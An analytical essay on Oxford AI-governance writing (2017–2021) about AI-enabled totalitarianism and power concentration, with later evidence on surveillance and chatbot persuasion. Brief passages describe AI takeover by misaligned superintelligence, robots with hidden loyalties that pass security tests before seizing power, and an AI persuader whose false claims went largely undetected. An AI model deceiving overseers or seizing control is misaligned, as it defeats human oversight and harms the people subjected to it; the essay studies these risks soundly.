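# Robust totalitarianism and the concentration of power in Oxford writing on AI governance, 2017–2021

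## Who at Oxford was writing about AI and power, and what did they start from?

Between 2017 and 2021, a handful of researchers at the University of Oxford wrote about how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might change the distribution of power. They worried that a government, a company or a few individuals could use it to take control of a society, or of the whole world, and keep that control for a very long time. Allan Dafoe, the political scientist who led much of the work, called the extreme case "robust totalitarianism", meaning roughly totalitarian rule that AI makes easier to establish and harder to remove. He and his colleagues also asked who should share in the wealth that AI would create, and who should decide how to use the technology.

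Most of these researchers belonged to one of two organisations. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed, ran from 2005 to 2024. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which Dafoe led, began within FHI and left Oxford University in 2021.

### Two institutions

Bostrom founded FHI in 2005, initially for three years, to study large questions about the future of civilisation. Sandberg (2024), who worked there, tells its history at length in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, but warns that his account is neither unbiased nor complete. FHI's first funding, £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, came from James Martin through the Oxford school that now bears his name. According to Sandberg, the Martin School provided 60 per cent of FHI's funding up to 2016, and the reinsurance company Amlin and private donors provided 20 per cent each.

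AI was not yet central to FHI's work in its early years, when it had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom and much of their work concerned the ethics of enhancing human abilities. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on threats to humanity's survival, and the chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence* (2014). The book had sold more than 250,000 copies according to *AI*, a case study that the University of Oxford submitted to the 2021 national assessment of research. FHI then began to receive larger grants. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz helped to set up, gave it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The second gift was the largest that Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had ever received, but according to Sandberg a large part of it stayed unspent because the faculty limited and later froze hiring.

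Sources give different founding dates for the governance group because it changed its name and its home. GovAI lists two predecessors, a research group at Yale in 2016 and the Governance of AI Program at Oxford in 2017, and dates its own founding to 2018. Sandberg counts from 2017, when Dafoe joined FHI. The university's case study lists Dafoe as staff only from 4 September 2018, eight days after he published the research agenda that did much to shape the new field.

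Sandberg explains that FHI's members wanted such a group because they had come to think that solving the technical problem of safe AI might not be enough, since people would still have to develop and deploy the safe systems well. The group was small. Dafoe spoke of "almost a dozen" people in a podcast interview, *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). In its annual report for the same year, GovAI (2018) counted five full-time researchers and a network of affiliates. Besides its share of FHI's funds, it had $276,000 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, and had worked with the political scientist Baobao Zhang on a $250,000 grant.

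GovAI became FHI's largest team and then left. Sandberg says it left to escape the Philosophy Faculty's administrative restrictions. In the announcement, *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, its leaders said it was also leaving partly because most of its members already worked at other universities, companies and think tanks. GovAI became legally separate but kept its base in the same Oxford building as FHI. Ben Garfinkel, who had been a researcher with the group for five years, became acting director, and Dafoe became president. By July 2022 Open Philanthropy had given the group nearly $3 million, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*. GovAI now says it focuses mainly on the threats that general-purpose AI may pose to security, and that it also supports work on other issues, including inequality and unaccountable decisions by companies.

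FHI had about 40 staff at its peak, just before the pandemic. In 2020 the faculty stopped it from raising money or hiring. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. In its closing statement, which the journalist Tom Ough quotes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, FHI blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" from the faculty. That statement and Sandberg's history come from FHI's side of the quarrel, although Sandberg concedes that the institute put too little effort into university politics.

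### Five texts

The writing on power that came out of these years is not long. Five texts carry most of it.

- 2016 to 2020: Bostrom, Dafoe and Carrick Flynn, "Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI". A paper on which properties deserve extra weight when we judge policies for a world with superintelligent machines.
- July 2017 to August 2018: Dafoe, "AI Governance: A Research Agenda". A map of open questions for a new field, with robust totalitarianism among the extreme risks.
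- 2019: Remco Zwetsloot and Dafoe, "Thinking About Risks From AI: Accidents, Misuse and Structure". A short article arguing that AI can also do harm by changing the incentives of everyone around it, without a malfunction or a villain.
- 2020: Cullen O'Keefe and five colleagues, "The Windfall Clause". A proposal that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits.
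- 2021: Garfinkel, "Is Democracy a Fad?". An essay on whether democracy would last in an economy that no longer needed human workers.

The first of these has had several titles. The notes to Dafoe's podcast interview list it as "Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence", and the university's case study lists the 2020 chapter as "Public Policy and Superintelligent AI". The paper reached version 4.3 in 2018.

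Eight people wrote the five texts, and Dafoe wrote or co-wrote four of them, so a claim about what "Oxford" thought is usually a claim about Dafoe and two or three of his colleagues. Dafoe had come to the subject from the study of war, and few others were working on it at first. In 2017, when he spoke at a conference of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money, he was still an assistant professor at Yale with an associate's post at FHI. He repeated a remark from a recent meeting of AI researchers that AI strategy was where AI safety had been two years earlier, when only a handful of people in the world worked on it full time.

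### The ideas behind them

Bostrom's earlier definition of existential risk made tyranny a subject for an institute worried about human extinction. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. The second half of the definition includes disasters that kill nobody. He wrote that a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade would be horrible, but he classed it as endurable because humanity could eventually recover. On this view, a tyranny is an existential risk only if it is permanent and reaches all of humankind, which is why so much of the later argument is about whether AI could make a regime last.

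In a 2017 talk, Dafoe argued for caring about such remote possibilities by estimating how many future lives were at stake. He supposed that a billion people live on Earth at any one time and that humanity continues for a billion years. At about a century per life, that makes 10,000 trillion lives, so even a tiny reduction in the chance of losing them is worth a great deal. He offered the figures as an aid to thought and asked his audience not to take them too seriously. The argument applies directly to extinction, which would prevent those lives. A permanent totalitarian regime might not prevent any of them, so applying the argument to totalitarianism requires the further premise that lives under such a regime would be much worse than the lives people could otherwise have had.

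Superintelligence is general artificial intelligence that greatly exceeds human ability in practically every field. Alignment, also called the control problem, is the problem of getting such a system to do what the people directing it intend, and an aligned AI here means one that does so reliably. In his talk, Dafoe explained the problem by borrowing from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Engineers build systems that optimise very hard for a stated goal, and if they state the goal wrongly, the system optimises for the wrong thing. Dafoe distinguished this from the fear that machines will suddenly wake up and decide to get rid of humans. Bostrom's example in 2002 was a machine that is asked to solve a mathematical problem, turns the whole solar system into a calculating device and kills the person who asked.

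By 2014 Bostrom also had terms for describing power over the whole world. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, used "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the main features of its domain, including taxation. He meant the term to be neutral, covering a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a friendly superintelligent machine, or a moral code that everyone enforced on everyone else. He thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form, mainly because human beings had moved from bands to chiefdoms to nation states and the trend seemed to be continuing. A singleton could end arms races, which he thought was good, but he also saw a danger. When a single state ruins itself today, its neighbours may overtake or invade it, its people may emigrate,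 and its reformers have better-run countries to copy. A bad singleton would face none of these pressures, and with good enough surveillance and "mind control" it might be "perpetually stable". One route to a singleton was a technological breakthrough that let one agency stop all the others from catching up. In *Superintelligence* he called a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world a decisive strategic advantage, and argued that the faster machines went from human level to far beyond it, the more likely a single project was to gain one.

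The concept of totalitarianism comes from an older literature. A totalitarian regime seeks to control all of public and private life and tolerates no organised opposition, whereas an ordinary dictator may demand only political obedience. The EA Forum's *Totalitarianism*, an encyclopedia entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, cites the standard account by the political scientists Carl Friedrich and Zbigniew Brzezinski. With Nazi Germany, Fascist Italy and the Soviet Union in mind, they listed six features that they thought occur together: an official ideology covering every part of life, a single mass party usually led by one man, terror by a secret police, a near-monopoly of mass communication, a near-monopoly of weapons, and central direction of the economy. They held that the two near-monopolies depended on modern technology. If so, new technology could affect them,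 and the entry names four AI technologies that might: lie detection, persuasion, autonomous weapons and ubiquitous surveillance. It also says that AI might destabilise such regimes.

The philosopher Hannah Arendt wrote that totalitarian ideologies want to transform human nature itself, not merely society. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, sets this passage against Bostrom's definition and uses it to criticise him for treating genocide as a local disaster, when those who commit it are trying to remake the human condition permanently. The criticism has some force. Bostrom sorted disasters by how far they reach and whether the victims can recover, so an attempt at permanent change that stops at one country's borders falls outside his highest class, whatever the perpetrators intended.

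A singleton differs from a totalitarian state. North Korea is commonly called totalitarian but is one of many states, while a democratic world republic would be a singleton and could leave people's private lives alone. The Oxford authors' worst case is a state that is both, because it has total control over everyone and nobody lives outside it.

### Whom does it obey?

Two adjacent entries in Bostrom's 2002 paper show the problem that runs through all the later texts, which is that making an AI obey perfectly does not settle whom it obeys. In the first, "flawed superintelligence", the builders give the machine the wrong goals, and it takes over and carries them out. In the second, a "repressive totalitarian global regime", the machine works as intended, but a small group controls the first superintelligence and selects its goals. The world ends up reflecting "the idiosyncratic values" of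 the machine's owners or designers.

Bostrom wrote only two short paragraphs about that second scenario, with almost nothing on how the small group would get control, who would try to stop them, or what the rest of the world would be doing meanwhile. He put it in a class of outcomes to which he assigned "substantial probability", but said that whether it counted as a catastrophe depended on the owners' values. He put a neighbouring scenario, in which a fundamentalist movement takes over the world and uses surveillance to put down every revolt, in a class that he thought much less likely than sudden extinction.

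Dafoe wrote about the politics of AI. In 2017 he divided the work on dangerous AI into AI safety, which tries to build systems that do not misbehave, and AI strategy, which deals with the people and governments around them. Progress on alignment would not answer one of the strategy questions he mentioned, which he attributed to Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, the heads of OpenAI and DeepMind: what voting rule should we use for control of our superintelligence once we have built it?

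Progress on alignment could make one of the dangers worse. In the podcast interview, Dafoe argued that many authoritarian governments have fallen because the army would not fire on citizens, and that autonomous weapons with their own chain of command could remove that protection. He thought the AI of the time was already good enough for this. An unreliable robot army would be a risk to the ruler who deployed it, but alignment could make it do exactly what its commander intends, with no soldiers who might refuse. Engineers could try to design weapons that reject unlawful orders, but somebody would have to decide which orders those are, and a ruler who can rewrite the instructions could remove the restriction.

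## What did the 2018 research agenda mean by "robust totalitarianism"?

*AI Governance* (Dafoe 2018), which uses the phrase, introduces researchers to a new field and sets out the questions Dafoe thought they should study, from forecasting technical progress to designing world institutions. About two of its 53 pages deal with how AI could change a country's form of government. Dafoe warned in the preface that he had concentrated on extreme risks because his readers cared most about them, and that this did not imply they were likely. He added that some of his sentences summarised "a large body of thought". Most of what he wrote about totalitarianism is in sentences of that kind, so readers have to reconstruct some of what he meant.

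### Four sources of catastrophe

Dafoe listed four ways in which advanced AI could lead to catastrophe, and thanked Daniel Dewey for suggesting such a clear statement of them. The first is robust totalitarianism. The second is war between great powers. AI might make a first strike very attractive, shift power so fast that a rival attacks before it is too late, or speed up a crisis until nobody can manage it. The third is a failure of alignment in machines far more capable than people, leading to extinction or another permanent loss. The fourth is "value erosion from competition". Even in a peaceful world with aligned machines, each actor might repeatedly have to choose between what it ultimately values and what keeps it competitive.

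Dafoe described the totalitarian risk in two sentences. In the first, he named the technologies that could enable it: advanced lie detection, social manipulation, autonomous weapons, and ubiquitous sensors and digital footprints. In the second, he wrote that power could shift "away from publics, towards elites and especially leaders", which would leave democracies vulnerable to "totalitarian backsliding, capture, and consolidation". He cited no sources for these claims, whereas for the risk from misaligned machines he cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and other works.

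Dafoe put robust totalitarianism first in the list, but the list was not a ranking, since elsewhere he called the effect of AI on international security potentially the most important of the political questions. He also thought politics could produce a catastrophe before machines reached human level, and gave "oppressive totalitarianism" as one example, so he did not make totalitarianism depend on superintelligence.

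Dafoe treated all four risks as harms that fall on people other than those who cause them, and thought that the right institutions could greatly reduce the risks and perhaps eliminate them. This remedy suits totalitarianism less well than war or misaligned machines, because a would-be tyrant tries to take over the institutions that are supposed to stop him. Dafoe returned to this difficulty near the end of the agenda, where he wanted institutions that would resist "drift and hijacking". He listed the protections that countries already use against "totalitarian capture", including free elections, independent courts, protected rights, divided powers and federalism. He accepted that AI might make older insights about government less relevant, but he did not examine which of these protections would still work against the technologies he feared.

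### Reinforced, robust or resilient

Dafoe wrote "reinforced totalitarianism" in the abstract and "robust totalitarianism" in the body, and defined neither term where he used it. The two words suggest different dangers. "Reinforced" most naturally describes existing dictatorships that use AI to strengthen their hold, whereas the paragraph on "robust" totalitarianism is about democracies that turn into dictatorships. He also wrote of "global tyranny", although his discussion of forms of government is about what happens inside a single country.

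Dafoe came closest to defining the term when he asked whether surveillance, persuasion and robotics would make totalitarian systems "more capable and resilient". A more capable regime can do more to its subjects, and a more resilient one is harder to remove. Another passage supports the second sense. In discussing a possible world agency for AI, he asked how to build a government that is "robust against sliding into totalitarianism". "Robust" there describes a government that resists change, so robust totalitarianism is presumably totalitarianism that resists change.

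Later writers were more specific. The EA Forum entry on totalitarianism suggests defining robust totalitarianism as a form that is particularly effective at enforcing its ideology and preventing internal and external threats. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* uses the term "expansionist stable totalitarianism", which makes explicit that the regime both lasts and spreads.

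### Wealth, surveillance and persuasion

What reasons Dafoe gave are in section 4.1 of the agenda. He began with what makes a government liberal and democratic, such as elections that hold it to account, public debate in a legislature and a free press. Many things affect whether a country has these, and he picked out six that AI might change: control over wealth, and the technologies of surveillance, repression, persuasion, personal advice and collective action. He thought the subject mattered because it bears on whether democracy survives in the long run, on the character of the governments that will lead in AI, such as those of China and the United States, and on what kinds of world institutions are feasible.

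On wealth, he wrote only that researchers should review the large literature on inequality and government. In the next section he explained why AI might concentrate wealth further. A digital product costs almost nothing to copy, so the best firm can take most of a market, and AI increases the number of products that firms can digitise. Machines also take over middle-income jobs. More of a country's income then goes to the owners of capital and less to workers, and because ownership is more unequal than earning power, inequality rises. He expected the workers' share to keep shrinking with human-level AI.

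This explains how a few people could become very rich, but not how they would end democracy. The political studies that Dafoe cited are about voters. In surveys from 17 European countries, people whose jobs were easier to automate favoured redistribution more. In 15 European democracies, people more exposed to automation supported nationalist and radical-right parties more, and in the United States exposure was associated with support for Donald Trump in 2016. Automation may therefore change how people vote, but these studies do not show that it would stop them voting. Three years later, Garfinkel tried to link labour to democracy.

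Dafoe was more specific about surveillance. People produce revealing data when they type search queries and emails, when their phones broadcast identifying codes that show where they are, and when cameras recognise their faces. He thought it plausible that such data, together with systems for detecting emotions and lies, would soon reveal a person's behaviour, intentions, psychology and friends. Power would shift towards whoever could use this information, which he thought would plausibly reinforce government authority, "and thus authoritarian systems".

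I think the word "thus" skips a step.

Knowing more about its citizens makes a government stronger, and if the state is already authoritarian, this strengthens authoritarian rule. But an elected government that voters and courts can still control becomes authoritarian only if someone also uses the information against opponents, judges or journalists without being stopped or punished.

Persuasion is the weakest part of the case. Dafoe included "scalable and effective persuasion" among the technologies that could shift power radically to states, but did not explain why states would benefit more than opposition parties, companies or foreign governments. If everyone can afford the technology, it gives a ruler no special advantage unless he also controls how people communicate with each other, the near-monopoly that Friedrich and Brzezinski described. Experiments since 2018 have measured how well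 AI persuades, but they don't show who will get to use it.

The technologies look more dangerous in combination. A state could map a network of friends, identify the people who hold it together, question them with a reliable lie detector, and break up the group before it acted in public. Dafoe wrote more briefly that a willing state might be able to "monitor and disrupt groups working against it".

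### The soldiers who might refuse

His most concrete argument is that a dictator with autonomous weapons would no longer need the consent of officers and soldiers, which has been a check on leaders in the past. These weapons can select and attack targets without a person deciding each time. The argument takes up one sentence in the agenda, and he also made it in the podcast interview.

Dafoe gave no source or example in the agenda, but soldiers have both defended and abandoned governments in the past. In June 1989, troops in Beijing fired on civilians and the Communist Party stayed in power. That December, the Romanian army changed sides and Nicolae Ceaușescu fell. Soldiers are therefore an unreliable check, and losing that check would matter most in countries where they would have refused orders.

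Partial automation could weaken the check that soldiers place on a ruler long before machines could replace a whole army. A ruler who needs a tenth as many soldiers can keep the most loyal tenth, pay them well and watch them closely. But holding a city requires guarding buildings, searching houses and making arrests as well as killing, and a ruler who needs people for these jobs still has to worry about whether they will turn up.

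A harder problem for the argument is that somebody has to program, repair and update the weapons, and whoever can change their instructions could turn them against the ruler. A conspiracy against him might then need a few engineers rather than the several regiments it once needed. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes how leaders could replace human staff with AI systems loyal only to themselves, and so stage a coup without winning human supporters. It also describes how the heads of an AI project could build military robots with a hidden loyalty, which would pass every security test and later seize power for their makers. The soldier argument therefore gives a good reason to think that AI would make repression easier, but a much weaker one to think that any particular ruler would be safe.

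### What could strengthen citizens

Dafoe thought some effects of AI might not favour rulers. He suggested that people could use surveillance to hold officials to account, and that cryptography might reduce the usual conflict between security and privacy. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it. Secure multiparty computation lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing each other their inputs. The police could use such methods to search messages for evidence of a crime without reading the ones that don't match.

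Dafoe cited several people for this idea, including Garfinkel, who gave a talk called "The Future of Surveillance Doesn't Need to Be Dystopian" in June 2018. That year Garfinkel also wrote a review for FHI of recent developments in cryptography and their possible long-term consequences, and Dafoe called the review excellent.

These methods could let a democracy look for terrorists without building an archive of everybody's private life that a later ruler would inherit. But they do not determine what the police may search for. A government that made criticism a crime could search for critics, and the encryption would protect only people who had not criticised it. A better safeguard would be to divide the keys among several bodies, such as a court, the police and a parliamentary committee, so that no search could run unless all of them agreed. This would restore something like a soldier's power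 to refuse orders, as long as the bodies stayed independent.

Dafoe also imagined AI advisors that would help citizens take part in politics with better information and less effort. He expected them to arrive late, because he thought they might require something close to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. If he was right, the tools of repression would come first, and citizens would have to withstand them until the advisors arrived. His guess about timing now looks poor, because chatbots that could explain a ballot paper were in wide use by 2023. However, an advisor can help citizens against the state only if the state does not control the advice.

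Dafoe's suggestions for collective action include a conditional voting pledge. In most American elections the candidate with the most votes wins, even without a majority. People who prefer a third party often vote for one of the two main candidates because they expect a third-party vote to be wasted. He imagined a citizen who promises to vote for the third party if 40 per cent of the rest of the electorate agrees to do the same. If too few people sign, nobody has to waste a vote. If enough sign and everyone votes, the main candidates share the remaining 60 per cent, and the third party wins unless one of them gets more than 40 per cent.

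The scheme depends on an honest count and a legal third party. Under a dictatorship, the equivalent would be a promise to join a protest if 100,000 others will, and the police would want the list of people who had signed. Dafoe proposed scraping social media to find supporters of neglected political positions, a method that would also work well for finding dissidents. Cryptography could perhaps hide the names until enough people had signed. Dafoe mentioned "crypto-economic" coordination in passing but did not say how it would work.

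Lie detection could also help either leaders or citizens, presumably depending on whether citizens can test their leaders too. The list of catastrophic risks includes it as a tool of totalitarian control. In section 4.1, Dafoe suggested that reliable detection of lies in video and audio could encourage greater sincerity, or else self-delusion, in a passage for which he thanked the researcher Carl Shulman.

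### Seizure, control and duration

Dafoe's phrase combines the claims that AI would make total power easier to seize, let a ruler control people more deeply, and make the regime last longer. Any one of these could be true without the others. For example, a clique might use AI to take over a country but collapse from infighting within a year. A regime might also last for centuries while taking little interest in what its subjects do at home.

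Dafoe's strongest argument was that AI could deepen a ruler's control. Cheap surveillance would let a ruler identify his opponents, and autonomous weapons would let him act against them even when people would refuse to. One can doubt how well these technologies would work, but the argument does explain how they would lead to deeper control.

Dafoe mostly asserted that power would be easier to seize. "Backsliding" and "capture" describe a democracy's fall, but his argument about soldiers starts with a dictator already in office. He did not explain how an elected leader would get sole command of an automated army, or what the legislature and the courts would do in the meantime. The only possible start of an explanation is in the agenda's discussion of international races to build AI, where he observed that competitors have strong incentives to trade away accountability and democracy for an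 advantage. A government might therefore gather emergency powers to win a race and keep them afterwards, but he did not draw that conclusion.

Section 4.1 gives even less support for the idea that such a regime would last. Dafoe uses the words "robust", "resilient" and "consolidation", but the only support for them is whatever follows from better repression. Better repression would help against a popular revolt, and automated troops would help against a mutiny. But Nazi Germany fell because it lost a war, and Soviet terror eased after Stalin died. Dafoe doesn't explain how AI would protect a regime from foreign enemies or a struggle over the succession. Bostrom's singleton avoids the first problem because it has no foreign enemies, but Dafoe was writing here about governments that have neighbours. On succession, 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* later suggested that a regime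 could use AI systems, which do not die, to keep itself unchanged for millennia. That would still work only if living officials who wanted to change the systems' instructions were unable to do so.

### Adamczewski's criticism

Tom Adamczewski, an early critic of arguments like these, worked in the same group. He wrote *A shift in arguments for AI risk* at the Governance of AI Programme in February 2019 and credited Garfinkel with many of the ideas. He published it that May, despite what he called significant flaws, because he was starting a new job. Adamczewski (2019) observed that people who prioritized AI had begun to do so for different reasons. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had argued in detail that the alignment problem and a sudden jump in machine abilities would likely lead to existential catastrophe. Newer arguments dropped one or more of those parts, and their proponents had generally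 worked them out in less detail.

Adamczewski discussed several newer arguments that have nothing to do with alignment, including misuse, great-power war and the erosion of values through competition. He found that they did not depend on a sudden jump, but that the harms were "rarely existential in scale". His post had a section on robust totalitarianism, and the EA Forum cites it for the possibility that AI could destabilise totalitarian systems or prevent them from arising. A commenter who summarised the post for the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, drew from it a further objection to all these arguments, that it was unclear why they applied to AI in particular and not to any important technology.

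The complaint about detail is fair for section 4.1, which gives inequality two sentences and makes no separate argument about persuasion. But Dafoe had told his readers that he was writing a list of questions. The problem arose when others used it as evidence. The EA Forum entry, for instance, cites section 4.1 for the claim that AI may cause democracies to slide into totalitarianism, which Dafoe did least to support.

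Dafoe's case is distinctive in its claim about human helpers. Earlier weapons needed people to fire them, and earlier secret police needed people to read the letters they opened. Machines that can do both jobs would remove this dependence, and they would not need a sudden jump in ability to do so, a point Adamczewski recognised about such arguments generally. The objection that the same case could be made about any important technology is therefore weaker, though it has some force against the claim about persuasion, since dictators had radio and film.

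Adamczewski was right about the scale of the risk that Dafoe had shown. Section 4.1 contains no argument that a tyranny would be permanent or worldwide, as Bostrom's definition of an existential risk requires. Dafoe called the risk catastrophic, a lower standard that a regime would meet if it ruined the lives of a billion people for fifty years.

An estimate that Stephen Clare later made for 80,000 Hours shows how much the risk depends on permanence. He supposed a 10 per cent chance that AI gives whoever controls it a decisive advantage, a 3 per cent chance that a totalitarian state gains that advantage first or that whoever gains it becomes totalitarian, and a 1 per cent chance that the regime can then entrench itself for ever. Multiplying these gives a chance of about 1 in 30,000, but if the last figure were 50 per cent, the result would be about 1 in 670. In *David Althaus's Shortform*,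 Althaus said he thought the risk was considerably higher than Clare did, though he admitted that he had not thought much about the number. However, he was estimating the chance that a totalitarian regime controls a non-trivial fraction of humanity's future, which it could do without ruling everyone or lasting for ever.

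## What has evidence since 2018 shown about the mechanisms the agenda named?

When Dafoe listed dangerous technologies, hardly anyone had measured what they do for a government that uses them. Five years later, *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) reported that there was still almost no systematic evidence that AI helps a state keep political control, and provided some. Researchers have since learned a fair amount about how facial recognition affects protest and how chatbots affect opinions. It is harder to find out whether such effects keep a regime in power, because protest is only one of the things that can bring it down.

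### Facial recognition and protest in China

Beraja and colleagues collected 9,267 reports of local unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 from an automated database of world news. They matched these with government contracts, including 28,023 that police and other security agencies had signed with facial-recognition companies. Police bought more of the technology in the three months after unrest in their area.

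This makes the effect of the technology hard to measure. If police buy AI where people protest, the places with the most AI may have many protests even if the AI works. The economists therefore used the weather, which the police do not control. When people are protesting somewhere in China, conditions such as rain and thunder in other places affect whether people there join in. The economists tested whether weather that favours protest led to less unrest where the police had already bought more AI than where they had bought less.

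It did. They measured everything in standard deviations, a unit that reflects how much places typically differ. In their main estimate, the effect of favourable weather on unrest was about

0.92 − 0.23 × (the police's stock of AI),

where a stock of zero means the average. A place with an average stock therefore had an effect of 0.92, and a place one standard deviation above average had 0.69, a quarter less. Where the police had bought high-resolution cameras as well, a similar increase in the two together cut the effect at least in half. Cameras alone did not help.

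AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect. This makes it less likely that the result for police AI arises only because well-run cities buy more technology and have fewer protests. But the police estimate is not very precise. In two of the four versions that the economists report for AI alone, it is statistically significant only at the 10% level, the loosest conventional threshold. Police forces also choose how much AI to buy, and a force that invests in software may also recruit more informers.

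A larger study, *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, offers similar evidence. According to its abstract, the study used 8.2 million street photographs to locate cameras and compared their locations with those of 136,330 protests. Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. Cameras without facial recognition discouraged protests within about 200 metres, but some protests appeared to move slightly further away, and these cameras had no reliable effect on a city's total. The paper's explanation is that cameras make people careful about where they protest, whereas facial recognition lets the police find organisers before a protest grows.

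These systems still depend on people. China employs "grid workers", who each watch over a set of households and settle disputes. *Under Watchful Eyes*, published by the Social Science Research Council, found that more human agents made complaints less likely to grow into unrest, but more cameras did not. The agents know their neighbourhoods and can offer reassurance or promise to look into a problem. They also lose points in their assessments if they fail to settle complaints.

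The sociologist Han Zhang found that Chinese cities have begun to monitor the grid workers who watch residents. These workers carry phones that track their movements, and they must upload live photographs to prove that they are on patrol. Zhang studied 51,611 government contracts and found that protests fell in cities that monitored their workers this way, according to a summary by the Population Studies and Training Center, *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026). Dafoe expected AI to free rulers from depending on human helpers. In China it also seems to make those helpers more obedient, which may serve a ruler nearly as well and requires much less capable machines.

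Two groups of critics doubt that all this gives a government secure control. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that false alarms limit how useful prediction is to a dictator. Suppose a system is 99 per cent accurate and scans a million people, of whom ten are real threats. It will find nearly all ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people. The government can ignore most of the alerts, which makes the system useless, or pursue them and anger thousands of innocent people. If it raises the threshold for an alert, it misses more of its real opponents. Better software reduces both kinds of error, but in their view it cannot remove the trade-off between false alarms and missed opponents.

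The arithmetic is right, but it applies to searching a whole population for future rebels. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at confirming a person's identity when the police already have a suspect, and someone photographed at a protest is already a suspect. The damage from false alarms also depends on how much anger a government can survive. In 2022, officials in Henan reportedly turned the health codes on bank depositors' phones red to stop them travelling to a protest. That November, anger at China's covid controls led to protests in many cities, and within weeks the government dropped most of the restrictions. The Communist Party stayed in power, and the police detained some of the protesters.

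The other critics are Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), who point out in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* that recorded dissent in China has kept rising while surveillance has grown. This is evidence against the idea that AI can end protest. It doesn't contradict the finding that AI prevents some protests, since nobody knows how many there would have been without it. They also think the technology may matter more in countries that are still becoming authoritarian. China built its system over decades on top of a dense network of informers and local officials, but a government without such a network can now buy much of the equipment as a package. If they are right, AI surveillance could help a leader dismantle a democracy, which is the step Dafoe explained least.

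Beraja and colleagues also found that the process might reinforce itself, because protest leads the police to buy AI and their money improves it. Companies that won a police contract after unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of nearly half, and became three times as likely to start exporting. Yet the economists do not think AI is the main reason for China's stability. The regime's control may also weaken over time as people get used to being watched. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, argue that monitoring makes Chinese citizens follow rules more closely at first, but that the effect fades as they learn how small the risk of punishment is.

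The evidence therefore supports the claim that facial recognition reduces protest, but whether it helps a regime survive is untested. Every city in these studies has the same national government, which did not fall during the period, so comparing cities cannot show whether surveillance kept it in power.

### Persuasion by machine

Dafoe gave no evidence that AI could persuade people on a large scale, but there is now a good deal. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, run between October 2025 and May 2026. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then discussed it by text message for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI trying to change their minds, without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something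 unrelated to politics.

The table shows how many points each group of human persuaders moved opinion relative to the control group, and how much further the AI moved it.

| Human persuaders | Number | Effect of the humans | Extra effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
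| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics themselves, were paid for about eight hours of preparation, and could win up to £1,000. Many then practised against the AI that had beaten them, which narrowed the gap but did not close it.

The AI seems to have won by writing more. Its messages averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers restricted the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the debaters who had practised against it. False claims persuaded participants about as well as true ones, and participants mostly could not tell when their partner was making things up. A government that does not care about the truth would apparently be almost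 as persuasive when lying, at least in a single conversation.

Most of the effect faded within months. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers asked 2,782 of the participants for their opinions again. The AI's effect in this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and those who had talked to the AI gave about 15 pence more on average than those who had talked to professional canvassers. When they could donate again some months later, neither group gave detectably more than people who had heard no appeal.

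The effect could be weaker or stronger in a dictatorship. The participants were paid volunteers who could leave the conversation, risked nothing by disagreeing, and didn't know who had instructed the chatbot. A citizen who knows that the government runs the chatbot may discount what it says or pretend to agree. But a state could have a chatbot talk to people every day for years and prevent anyone else from answering it. Hackenburg and colleagues do not know whether repeated conversations would make the effect last or grow.

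Changing someone's opinion of a policy is also different from stopping them from rebelling. Many people who hate a government stay at home because they expect everyone else to, so a ruler who can maintain that expectation does not need to make them like him.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest why AI persuasion might favour the powerful, which Dafoe did not explain. The richest organisations may get the best systems. Even if everyone can use the same systems, the companies that build them can decide which positions those systems argue for. A government that controlled those companies could presumably do the same. But the researchers also think cheap persuasion could help small campaigns compete with rich ones. Their experiments support the premise that AI can persuade people, but the claim that this would help a regime survive remains untested.

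### Lie detection

None of the work on surveillance or persuasion described above measured how well machines detect lies. Judging this part of Dafoe's case would require knowing their accuracy in real interrogations, where people have strong reasons to lie and the interrogator often never learns the truth. High accuracy in laboratory tests, where volunteers lie on instruction, would not be enough.

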